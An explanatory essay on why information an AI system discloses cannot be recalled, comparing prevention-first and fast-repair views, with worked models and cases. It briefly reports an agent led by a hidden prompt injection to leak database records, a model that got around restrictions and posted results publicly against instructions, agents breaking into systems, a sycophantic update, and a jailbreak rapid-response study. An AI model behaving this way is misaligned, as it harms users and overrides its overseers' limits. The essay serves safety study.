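# Private and Dangerous Information That Cannot Be Recalled After an AI Discloses It

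## What disclosure, patching and recall mean

An AI system makes a disclosure when one of its outputs gives information to someone who should not have it. Suppose a man asks his clinic's patient chatbot about an appointment, and it replies with a stranger's name and diagnosis. He reports the reply, and the company behind the chatbot fixes the fault within the hour. No patient sees such a reply after that, but the man still knows the stranger's diagnosis.

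The company has made a patch, a change to a deployed AI system that stops a fault from recurring. Recall would mean getting every holder, meaning any person or system with a copy, including archives and search indexes, to lose the information, so that things stand as they did before the disclosure. The exposure window is the time from when a fault could first disclose information until someone fixes the fault. At the clinic, it may be far longer than an hour, since the fault may have existed for weeks before the man asked his question.

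### Where a chatbot's information comes from

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model's learning is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that set the strength of the connections between the small processing units of its network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the model training data, which for the leading models is an immense number of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A later stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights further using smaller and more specialised data. Developers do not write facts into the weights one at a time, and nobody can look up a fact there as they would in a database.

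A model can also use text it was never trained on. When someone asks a question, the software around the model can fetch documents, database records or web pages and place them beside the question for the model to read. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which is the finished product that combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access, filters and other parts. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. A leak can start in either and has to be repaired where it started.

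Safeguards are measures developers add to try to stop a model from giving harmful answers. One is refusal training, in which developers reward the model during fine-tuning for declining harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this sort of training as the first line of defence but too weak to prevent all misuse alone. Developers of the most advanced models therefore also run classifiers as standard practice. These programs sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. One may check the question before the model receives it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Either can delay the answer and use more computing power.

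### Three kinds of disclosure

Models can leak personal data that they memorized in training. Memorization means storing specific training text in a model's weights so that the model can reproduce it, and extraction means getting the model to output that text. Larger models are more prone to memorization. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses leak especially easily from today's models. Training data also contains information that nobody meant to publish. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that several large developers use for training.

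Mireshghallah and Li nonetheless think that researchers have given too much weight to word-for-word reproduction of web pages. Researchers usually measure memorization by how much training text a model reproduces, but a model seldom repeats a passage exactly unless the passage recurs in its training data. Mireshghallah and Li regard text that appeared fewer than four times as a minor risk. Fine-tuning worries them more, because the dataset is small, the model trains on it several times, and the text often came from users.

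An AI system can show confidential material to the wrong user even if its weights contain nothing private. This happens when the system gives the model material from connected documents or another user's session that it should have withheld. The clinic's chatbot failed in this way. A search tool may ignore the permissions on a file, or the system may mix up two people's conversations. The risk is greater with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. Mireshghallah and Li describe an agent that had full access to a company's database and read a support ticket from a malicious user. The ticket contained hidden instructions, and the agent copied private records into the ticket, where the user could read them.

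Hazardous information is true information that helps someone cause serious harm. A model can assemble it from general knowledge learned across many texts, even if no single text contained it, which makes it hard to remove in advance. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a particular scientific paper, which a developer can delete from a dataset before training, with a general understanding of how to make a toxic molecule, which corresponds to no single item. Hazardous information also usually has no owner who could ask for it back. The people it endangers are not part of the conversation, and students and defenders may have good reasons to want the same facts. The severity of such a disclosure therefore depends heavily on uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI than with other sources alone.

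Some cases fit more than one of these kinds. Mireshghallah and Li show a research tool in ChatGPT finding the name of a person's cat in a comment in the code of a web page. The name was public, but hardly anyone would have come across it, and websites often use such details in security questions for people who have lost a password. The system put together personal information from scattered pieces that were each already available, much as it might put together hazardous information.

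### Kinds of patch

Developers have a range of repairs, and most of them leave the weights alone.

| Patch | Part of the system that changes |
|---|---|
| Input or output filter | The classifiers and other software around the model |
| New system prompt | The standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation |
| Access repair | The permissions and session handling that decide which documents and chats the model can read |
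| Further training or model editing | The existing weights |
| Retraining from scratch | The training data, and with it the entire set of weights |
| Rollback | The model as a whole, which an earlier version replaces |
| User, feature or tool limits | Who may use the system, how often, and what it may connect to |
| Withdrawal | The service itself, which goes offline |

The speed of these repairs varies a good deal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example unrelated to leaked information, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which softened much of the effect, and on Monday it started a rollback that took around 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the release began,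 and the rollback was complete after about five. OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the problem and judging how serious it was.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information in a model's weights and suppressing it. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data removes its influence, but this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Filters, system prompts and most forms of further training only make an unwanted output less likely. Researchers call both removal and suppression "unlearning", though strictly the word means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

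All of these repairs work only if the developer still controls the model. Bengio and colleagues note that a company can fix a model for every user at once if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights for download. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep running the unrepaired version.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, makes the same reservation about control. The repairs it lists range from blocking individual users to destroying the model and its data. It also mentions a United States Senate hearing at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic discussed ways to "recall" dangerous models from the market. This is recall in the carmaker's sense, which amounts to a patch. Even if a company took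 the clinic's chatbot off the market and wiped every server, the patient would still know the diagnosis.

### What recall would require

European lawmakers ran into the problem of recall well before chatbots. In a paper for ENISA, the European Union's network and information security agency, Druschel, Backes and Tirtea (2012), in *The right to be forgotten*, asked what it would take to make computer systems forget a piece of personal data on request. Someone would have to locate the data, track every copy and everything derived from it, decide whether the person asking has the right to have it erased, and then carry out the erasure. Leaving the legal entitlement aside, recall comes down to three conditions:

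1. Someone knows who every holder is.
2. Someone can reach every holder and has the means to make each of them delete the information.
3. Someone can verify that the deletion took place.

Druschel and colleagues thought the task feasible only in a "closed system", such as a corporate network where the company logs every request for data and can hold every user to account. They concluded that no purely technical solution exists on the open internet, because anyone can copy a public item and put it anywhere, and no one keeps track of the copies. They also allowed for weaker meanings of "forgetting", under which copies might survive if they are encrypted and no unauthorised person can decipher them, or if they are readable but search engines stop listing them. Neither of these outcomes is recall, though either may spare the person concerned a good deal of trouble.

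Verification is the condition that people most easily overlook. Copying ordinary digital data leaves no trace on the original, so a holder who has deleted one copy cannot prove that there was no other. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) explores a way around this using quantum physics. The owner of a message encodes it in quantum states and scatters random check bits through it at secret positions. Reading the message disturbs the check bits. To prove erasure, the holder measures everything in a way that destroys the message and publishes the results, which the owner compares with the secret list of check bits. Someone who reads only a few bits still has a fair chance of going undetected. The scheme also works only if the owner encoded the data this way before handing it over. A chatbot's answer is plain text, so the only assurance of its deletion is the holder's word and any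 penalties for breaking it.

### Where copies settle

Information cannot be recalled from someone who remembers it, even where the first condition holds. The clinic knows who read the diagnosis and can telephone him that afternoon, but nobody can make him forget it, so the second condition fails and there is no deletion to verify. Screenshots, photographs and notes are slightly easier to recall, because their owner can destroy them. However, Druschel and colleagues point out that no technical measure can stop a person from photographing a screen, or even detect that it has happened. If the man says that he took no picture, or that he erased it, the clinic has to rely on his word. If he has sent it to a friend, the clinic no longer knows everyone who has the information.

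The AI company's logs come closest to meeting all three conditions, since the company knows where they are and can delete them, and an auditor can check that it has. But companies often keep logs for a long time. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed the policies in force in September 2025. Anthropic kept ordinary consumer chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of their use in training and for five years otherwise, and it kept chats on which the user had given feedback for up to ten years. Google kept chats that its human reviewers had examined for three years, even when the user deleted them. Apps from other firms that pass questions on to a large model may also keep logs, and the people whose data is in them usually cannot know this. Deleting logs early can also cause a problem, because a log may be the only record of who received a disclosure, and without it the company may be unable to find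 the people who hold the information.

Caches are temporary copies that servers and browsers keep to deliver pages faster. It is usually possible to identify who operates a cache, but often not how many copies exist or where they are. ITPro's *Websites keep deleted photos, study shows* describes an early test in which University of Cambridge researchers uploaded photos to 16 social networking, blogging and photo-sharing sites and then deleted them. Thirty days later, seven of the sites had still not removed the photos. One of the researchers, Joseph Bonneau, blamed content delivery networks, the chains of servers that keep copies close to users.

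Archives and backups last longer because they are made to preserve data. A company may know that a backup tape exists but be unable to access it while it is disconnected in storage. Druschel and colleagues suggest that the company might have to keep a deletion request on file indefinitely and apply it when the tape is next connected. Data in private archives of public web pages is even harder to delete, since the owners need not tell anyone that the archives exist.

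When disclosed text enters another model's training data, all three conditions are likely to fail. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, may copy the text from a public site, or a provider may train on its users' chats. Some developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones. Most developers publish little about what their datasets contain, so the person concerned rarely learns which models were trained on the text. A developer can remove the text from the next model's dataset, but as Bogen and colleagues explain, no one can cleanly find and delete one item in the weights of a model that has already trained on it. Deletion is also hard to verify, because a model that doesn't produce the text in response to one question may still produce it in response to another.

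Full recall is therefore rare once information has left a closed system, and views differ on what a developer should do about that. One view is that disclosure is final, so only prevention works. A second is that fast repair still prevents most of the harm, because the harm grows with each person who receives the information. A third is that leaked information can lose its value even if copies survive, as a stolen password does once its owner resets it.

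## The view that a disclosure is final and only prevention works

People who hold that only prevention works start from an asymmetry. A clinic can still reveal a diagnosis it has kept private, but it cannot make the diagnosis private again once a stranger has read it. They argue that a developer who is unsure whether an answer is safe should withhold it, because the developer can relax an excessive restriction later but cannot withdraw what someone has learned. On this view, nearly all of the effort belongs before the system answers anyone.

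### The asymmetry in writing on dangerous information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard is something specific, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. Idea hazards look especially hard to recall because someone can delete a blueprint but will remember an idea that fits into one sentence.

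Bostrom also describes how someone can harm people who value their privacy simply by knowing what they wanted to keep to themselves. If so, part of the harm to the clinic's patient was complete when the man finished reading, whatever he did next. Trying to suppress information afterwards can make matters worse, since the attempt suggests that the information is worth having. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's book *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

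Bostrom never states outright that a secret can still be disclosed later but a disclosure cannot be undone. He comes closest when he quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory: "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." Oppenheimer was talking about guilt, but the physicists could not lose their knowledge of the bomb's design either.

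Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give advice in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that closely fits the asymmetry, though they don't state it explicitly either. They want scientists to decide how to handle dangerous results before anyone does the work, where possible, instead of when a paper is ready for publication. By then, a public argument about whether to release the results reveals to people with bad intentions which methods the experts fear. Uncertainty about a hazard, they write, is "usually a cause for caution rather than reassurance", because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information can become more dangerous with time, for instance if a laboratory technique it depends on gets much cheaper. Someone who can't use their copy now may therefore be able to use it in five years.

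The cases Lewis and colleagues describe show how hard it is to intervene late. In 2011 a virologist announced that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. A United States advisory board recommended against publishing this work and a related study, and a moratorium on such research followed. The moratorium was eventually relaxed, and under new policies officials now vet proposed experiments before funding them. Lewis and colleagues report that the argument about the original papers remains largely unresolved.

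A second case concerns excessive caution. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacterium, they contradicted the original finding by showing that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues rightly present this as a warning against too much secrecy, but it also illustrates that withholding information is easier to reverse than disclosing it. Withholding the sequence was a harmful mistake, and sharing samples corrected it within a few years. If the toxin had been as dangerous as it first seemed and the sequence had been public, there would have been no such simple remedy.

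### Option value

An AI developer can infer from the asymmetry which way to lean but not how far, which economists have a way to quantify. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain and concluded that in important cases the uncertainty is a reason to restrict them. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the argument. Someone must choose in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible, and nobody knows how much it will be worth in the second period until that period begins. Only preserving the land in the first period leaves both choices open in the second.

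Option value is what the owner gains by being able to decide in the second period, with the new knowledge, instead of deciding now based on averages. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let its model answer advanced questions in some branch of biology. The figures here are invented. Allowing the answers would bring benefits worth 5 in the first year. By the second year, the developer will know whether the answers are harmless or dangerous. There is a 90% chance that they are harmless, in which case they would bring benefits worth another 10, and a 10% chance that they are dangerous, in which case they would do harm worth 60. Withholding the answers is worth nothing in either year.

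- Allowing the answers now is worth 5 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60) = 8.
- Waiting a year, then allowing them only if they prove harmless, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better. A developer who forgot that it would learn something during the year would miss this. It would value the second year at its average, (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60) = 3, and allow the answers at once. The option value is the difference between 9 and 3. If X is the uncertain second-year value of allowing the answers, and E means the average weighted by probability, then

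option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

This is never negative, because a person who sees X before choosing can always do at least as well as someone who has to choose first.

The same arithmetic can also favor allowing the answers now. If the first-year benefit is 7 instead of 5, allowing them now is worth 10, and the developer should go ahead even though it can't take them back. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never denied that an irreversible action can be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces an action's net benefit, sometimes by a lot, and people still have to weigh what remains in the usual way.

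Waiting also has option value only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens independently of the irreversible step from learning that requires it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action gets stronger, and the practical question is how much is needed. An AI developer can test many dangers in private. Other faults may appear only when real users arrive, and then the developer may learn most of what it needs from a small release instead of a full one.

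Delay also has downsides. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that the benefits of an action often shrink while people wait, and that sometimes the opportunity passes. For example, a researcher who needs help with a vaccine during an outbreak cannot use an answer that arrives a year later.

The theory applies to choices, but most disclosures are accidents. Nobody at the clinic considered whether to tell the man a stranger's diagnosis. The irreversible choice came earlier, when the company connected its chatbot to patient records without knowing how well it would keep one patient's records separate from another's. People who put prevention first would say the company should have been cautious then.

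### Why a patch does less here than for other faults

Most faults in an AI system are in something its operator controls. If a bank's model produces the wrong credit score, the bank can fix the model and recompute the score. If a coding assistant writes a faulty function, a programmer can replace it. By then the applicant may already have lost a house, or the code may have deleted a customer's files. But the wrong score or faulty code does no further damage once someone replaces it, and the bank can often compensate the applicant.

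A disclosure takes effect in a person's memory or on their computer, which the developer does not control. It also cannot be corrected the way a wrong answer can. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, the operator can send the right one, and the patient can discard the first. The man at the clinic received a true diagnosis, so the clinic has no correction to send him unless it lies.

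For this reason, people who distrust fast patches regard disclosure as the clearest example of the problem. Software companies commonly release early and repair quickly, assuming that a repair roughly restores things to how they were. That assumption was reasonable when OpenAI rolled back the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but it would have failed if the update had leaked users' home addresses.

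### How many people hold the information when the patch arrives

A small model shows how much a fast repair can achieve. Suppose that a faulty system gives the same piece of information to r new people a day. The developer takes D days to detect the fault and another P days to repair it. The exposure window is D + P days, so the number of holders when the patch takes effect is

N = r(D + P).

These figures are invented. With 50 new recipients a day, 20 days to detection (D) and one day to repair (P), the number of holders (N) is 50 × 21, or 1,050. If the developer's engineers complete the repair in one hour instead, N is about 1,002, so working 24 times as fast reduces the number of holders by less than 5%. Even an instant repair would leave 1,000. Faster repair can reduce N by at most a fraction P/(D + P), which here is 1/21.

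After the patch, the AI creates no new holders, but the existing ones can. Let c be the rate at which each holder passes the information to someone new, and d the rate at which holders lose it by deleting or forgetting it. After t days the number of holders is

N·e^((c−d)t),

where e is the constant 2.718 that appears in all steady growth of this kind. The patch has no effect on c or d. If c − d is 0.02 a day, so that the number grows by about 2% daily, it doubles every 35 days, and 1,050 holders become about 7,760 after 100 days.

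| Time to detect | Time to repair | Holders at the patch | Holders 100 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1 day | 1,050 | 7,760 |
| 20 days | 1 hour | 1,002 | 7,400 |
| 2 days | 1 day | 150 | 1,110 |

The model leaves out sharing before the patch. If people pass information on at the same rate before the patch as after it, there are about 1,305 holders when the patch arrives instead of 1,050. The model also leaves out the limit on how many people care about any given secret, which eventually slows growth. For much leaked material, the number of holders probably shrinks from the start, since few people would bother to repeat the time of a stranger's appointment. If c − d is −0.02, the 1,050 holders fall to about 142 after 100 days. But the formula never reaches zero, and archives and search indexes can keep information after people have forgotten it.

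The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the view that only prevention works. Detecting the fault in two days instead of 20 doesn't prevent it, but reduces the number of holders from 1,050 to 150. The model gives strong reasons to doubt the value of a quick repair after slow detection, but much weaker reasons to doubt the value of quick detection.

### Harms that need many holders and harms that need one

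Some harms depend heavily on how many people have the disclosed information. If a person's home address leaks, the unwanted letters, visits and fraud attempts should increase roughly in proportion to the number of people who have it. Reducing that number by 5% would then reduce the harm by about 5%, which is a modest gain but matters to the people spared.

For other harms, one capable holder is enough. Lewis and colleagues compare a nuclear weapon, which only a large organisation resembling a state could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in a bank's software, which a single person could exploit. Suppose that each holder has the same independent chance q of being both able and willing to do the harm. The chance that at least one of them does it is

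1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is one in 1,000, again an invented figure, the chance is about 65% with 1,050 holders and 63% with 1,002, so repairing the fault in an hour hardly changes the danger. Once 7,760 people have the information, the chance is above 99.9%.

The holder who does the damage need not be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good, any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on personal judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one misjudges and goes ahead. The reference entry *Unilateralist's curse* gives leaks about weapons technology as an example. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, applies the idea to biology, where one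 scientist in 100 might pursue research that the other 99 would leave alone. A disclosure creates the same kind of group, and if 1,050 people hold the information, it can spread further because just one of them sincerely believes that the public ought to know.

The number of people who hold the information still matters when capable and willing people are very rare, because the chance of harm is then roughly proportional to it. If one person in a million is capable and willing, 1,050 holders produce a chance of about 0.1%, and halving the number of holders halves that chance. Reducing the number stops helping only when the group is already large enough to contain such a person. For the most dangerous biological information, such people may be rare enough that every avoided disclosure lowers the risk.

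### What supporters would do instead

If repair comes too late, the alternatives are to keep the information out of the model, find dangerous abilities before release, or control who receives the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, has listed such measures for biology and noted which appear in its members' published safety frameworks.

Developers can act as early as before training, through data filtering, which uses keyword lists and classifiers to remove documents such as detailed protocols for engineering dangerous pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum found this measure in the frameworks of some member firms but not all. However, the same knowledge of viruses that could help an attacker also helps people who design vaccines, and a model may still work out something dangerous from harmless material. Filtering also would not have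 helped the clinic, because its chatbot took the diagnosis from connected records. Preventing that disclosure would have required checking the man's identity and permissions before the model could read anything.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "high" level for biology in its safety framework, meaning that they could give meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* that the company would not release a model until it was satisfied that it had mitigated the risks, and that it was working on tests with outside biosecurity experts and with government institutes in the United States and Britain. This is close to what people who argue from irreversibility recommend, although OpenAI remained the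 judge of when the risks were low enough. The company also planned measures that could take place after a user had received an answer, including monitoring for suspicious activity, suspending accounts and involving the police.

A developer can also release a model in stages. It might start with a small group of outside researchers under a strict monitoring agreement and admit more people as its safeguards prove effective. Some members of the Frontier Model Forum had included this in their frameworks. Staged release fits the theory of option value because the developer learns from real use while few people could hold any disclosed information. Monitoring gets harder as the group grows.

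The most ambitious proposal is to give sensitive answers only to people who have proved who they are. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) points out that the same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. A filter that reads only the question cannot tell them apart, and users may lie about their purpose. Wybitul would have experts sort sensitive topics into categories, each with its own check. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. A moderately risky laboratory method might require proof of identity, at a one-time cost that Wybitul puts at under $2 per user. For the riskiest category, the user would need an official certificate in handling dangerous organisms. The system would refuse anyone who lacked the right credential and tell them how to get it.

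Wybitul estimates that even a badly designed version, one that demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of all queries. By comparison, a set of Anthropic's filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But the scheme is still a proposal, and Wybitul acknowledges that it would link people's real names to their questions, creating a new store of private data that could leak. It could also shut out honest researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificates. The Frontier Model Forum, which classed identity checks as experimental or proposed, adds that criminals can use stolen identities.

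In the model of holders, verification reduces r and, if it works, reduces q much more, since the people who pass are less likely to intend harm. It also meets the first condition for recall, because the developer knows who received each answer directly, though not whom those people told.

### From persistence to harm

The argument from irreversibility shows that information persists. To show that harm must follow, its supporters would also have to show that someone who has the information wants to use it, has the means, tries while it still works, and is not stopped. Each of these conditions fails in some cases.

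In biology, people who have dangerous information often lack the means to use it. Lewis and colleagues list money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire by doing a thing and seldom write down. They observe that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be terrorist. Companies that make DNA to order can also help prevent harm by comparing each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The Frontier Model Forum describes this screening as a potential chokepoint, because someone who has a dangerous design still needs the physical material. It also warns that, when it wrote, no law required screening and some suppliers did none. Still, screening works regardless of how many copies of the design exist, much as resetting a leaked password works regardless of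 how many people have seen it.

Publicity sometimes also helps defenders. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that an altered mouse virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Critics feared that someone might do the same to smallpox, a related virus. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Others thought the researchers should not have published it. The information could not be withdrawn, and it is still hard to say whether its release did more harm than good.

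Prevention can do damage too. Bostrom, whose definition of an information hazard the supporters of this view rely on, thinks the best response to such a hazard is in many cases to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He also warns that rules restricting information have often served special interests. An AI company that decides alone which subjects are too dangerous to discuss has some of the same temptation to serve its own interests, particularly if those subjects include its own failures.

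The word "final" needs some qualification. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it if they tried. By that standard, disclosing a patient's name to one man who forgets it within a week is less permanent than disclosing it in a public archive. Recall fails in both cases, but the patient is much better off in the first.

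The argument that only prevention works is therefore strongest where the harm requires nothing further from the person who has the information. Somewhat surprisingly, this makes it stronger for a patient's diagnosis than for a description of how to make a weapon. Someone with the description still has to find materials, acquire skills and escape notice, and other people have a chance to interfere at every stage. But if the man at the clinic is the neighbour or employer of the patient whose diagnosis he learned, the harm may already be done.

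## The view that fast repair prevents most of the harm

People who favour fast repair accept that the man at the clinic will still know the stranger's diagnosis. They care more about the patients whose records the chatbot has not yet shown to anyone. A fault that has run for a week may have leaked a few hundred records, but over a year it would leak thousands more, which the company can still prevent.

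Supporters also argue that some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a system, so testing before release would miss them. They add that no known safeguard stops every harmful answer, so a developer who waited for a perfect one would never release anything. They conclude that if some disclosures are unavoidable, their number depends largely on how quickly the developer repairs faults.

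### Counting the disclosures a patch prevents

In the invented example, a fault caused the AI to disclose information to 50 new people a day. The developer fixed it on day 21, after the AI had disclosed the information to 1,050 people. If the fault had stayed open for a year, the total would have been 50 × 365, or 18,250 people. The patch therefore prevented 17,200 disclosures, about 94% of the year's total.

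The patch recalled nothing, and all 1,050 people still have what they received. Someone who puts prevention first compares that number with the zero people who would have received anything from a faultless system, while someone who favours fast repair compares it with 18,250.

How much harm a fast repair prevents depends largely on whether the fault exposes one person's information or many people's. If it repeatedly discloses one patient's diagnosis, she loses her privacy on the first day, and the patch only limits how many people know. If it shows each user a different patient's record, the patch fully prevents the harm to the 17,200 patients whose records would otherwise have been disclosed.

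Some harms need only one capable and willing person. If one recipient in a million is such a person, closing the fault on day 21 instead of after a year reduces the chance of harm from about 1.8% to 0.1%. If one in 1,000 is, the chance falls only from near certainty to about 65%.

The figure of 17,200 also depends on the assumption that the fault would have lasted a year. If an unrelated update would have removed it after 60 days, the patch prevented only 1,950 disclosures. But the number of recipients may rise above 50 a day if, for example, one person discovers a way to get dangerous answers from a chatbot and posts it on a forum, where thousands of people find it. An early patch would then prevent the disclosures that would have occurred on the worst days.

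### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has made learning from use a principle of its safety work. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases a series of systems and uses what happens with each one to make the next safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post the company published in early 2025, explains the reasoning. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, in which problems with current systems are the best guide to later ones. In such a world, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

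Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account, accusing the company of rewriting its own history. He argued that the post tilts OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is especially strong for disclosures, because there is often no solid evidence that a system will reveal private or dangerous information until it has already done so.

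OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example of the company's approach. Staff using a new model that could work alone for very long periods saw it get around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and it concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do.

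One of those failures was a disclosure. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal chat service, but the model also posted them on a public website where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but several participants had already seen the method and used it. Six later record entries cited the posting. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which had picked up the method during another company's test. The information was harmless, and the pause may well have prevented worse episodes, but closing the posting did not take the method away from people who had already read it.

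OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the approach again on November 18, 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of *New York Times* reporting, Altman described the break-ins as lessons and argued that OpenAI knows no way to make the technology safe except by confronting reality. Some of the harm fell on organisations that had never agreed to bear it.

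### Where OpenAI puts prevention first

OpenAI said in a 2025 post that some future models might be too risky for general release, so it does not propose to learn about every danger by releasing a system and waiting. It might instead test those models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release their outputs rather than the models themselves.

OpenAI set firmer limits in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers dangers in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger must meet five criteria to be covered. One is that the harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Another is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that it has no feasible remedy. If a model reaches the "High" level of ability in one of these areas,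 OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release. At the "Critical" level, it requires them even during development.

OpenAI came close to the higher limit in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The 2025 framework had called for halting all further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The partial pause was milder, although OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

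For the gravest dangers, OpenAI agrees with the people who put prevention first. Fast repair has a supporting role. The framework lists the time taken to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, as one possible measure of how well monitoring works. But these rules cover only harms that are both severe and irremediable. The disclosure of a patient's diagnosis may be impossible to remedy, yet it falls far below the severity threshold. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but under this framework irreversibility alone is not enough to hold back a release.

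### An experiment in patching after one failure

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran the first systematic test of how well a developer can patch a model's safeguards after seeing only a few failures. They doubted that developers could get the safeguards right in advance, because people had broken some of the best published defences within hours of release, and a decade of research on a similar weakness in image-recognition systems had made limited progress.

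The researchers took six known jailbreak techniques and tried each one on sets of 100 harmful requests. They gave each defence a few successful examples to adapt to, as if a developer had just noticed them, and then measured how often new attempts succeeded. Some attempts used the same technique on different requests, and others used an altered version to imitate people who change their approach after a patch. The researchers repeated the test with three language models and checked whether the patched systems began to refuse harmless questions from real conversations.

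All five defences in the comparison relied on a separate language model that read an observed jailbreak and wrote imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each technique. The most successful defence used these imitations to further train a classifier that screens incoming questions.

With one example of each technique, this defence reduced the success rate of the same techniques by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly. When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attempts still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations.

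The result is impressive, but the experiment began after the developer had found a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, though not in time to stop it. They measured how much a patch achieves after that, but not how many people might receive harmful answers before the developer noticed the problem.

Peng and colleagues wrote that for their approach to work outside the laboratory, the developer has to find a new jailbreak before malicious people exploit it and then update the system quickly. The patch also has to work on variations that nobody has seen yet, and individual failures have to be fairly minor. If a single answer can directly cause substantial harm, they wrote, rapid response alone may be inadequate. They also warned that attackers who know how a system adapts might design new techniques around it.

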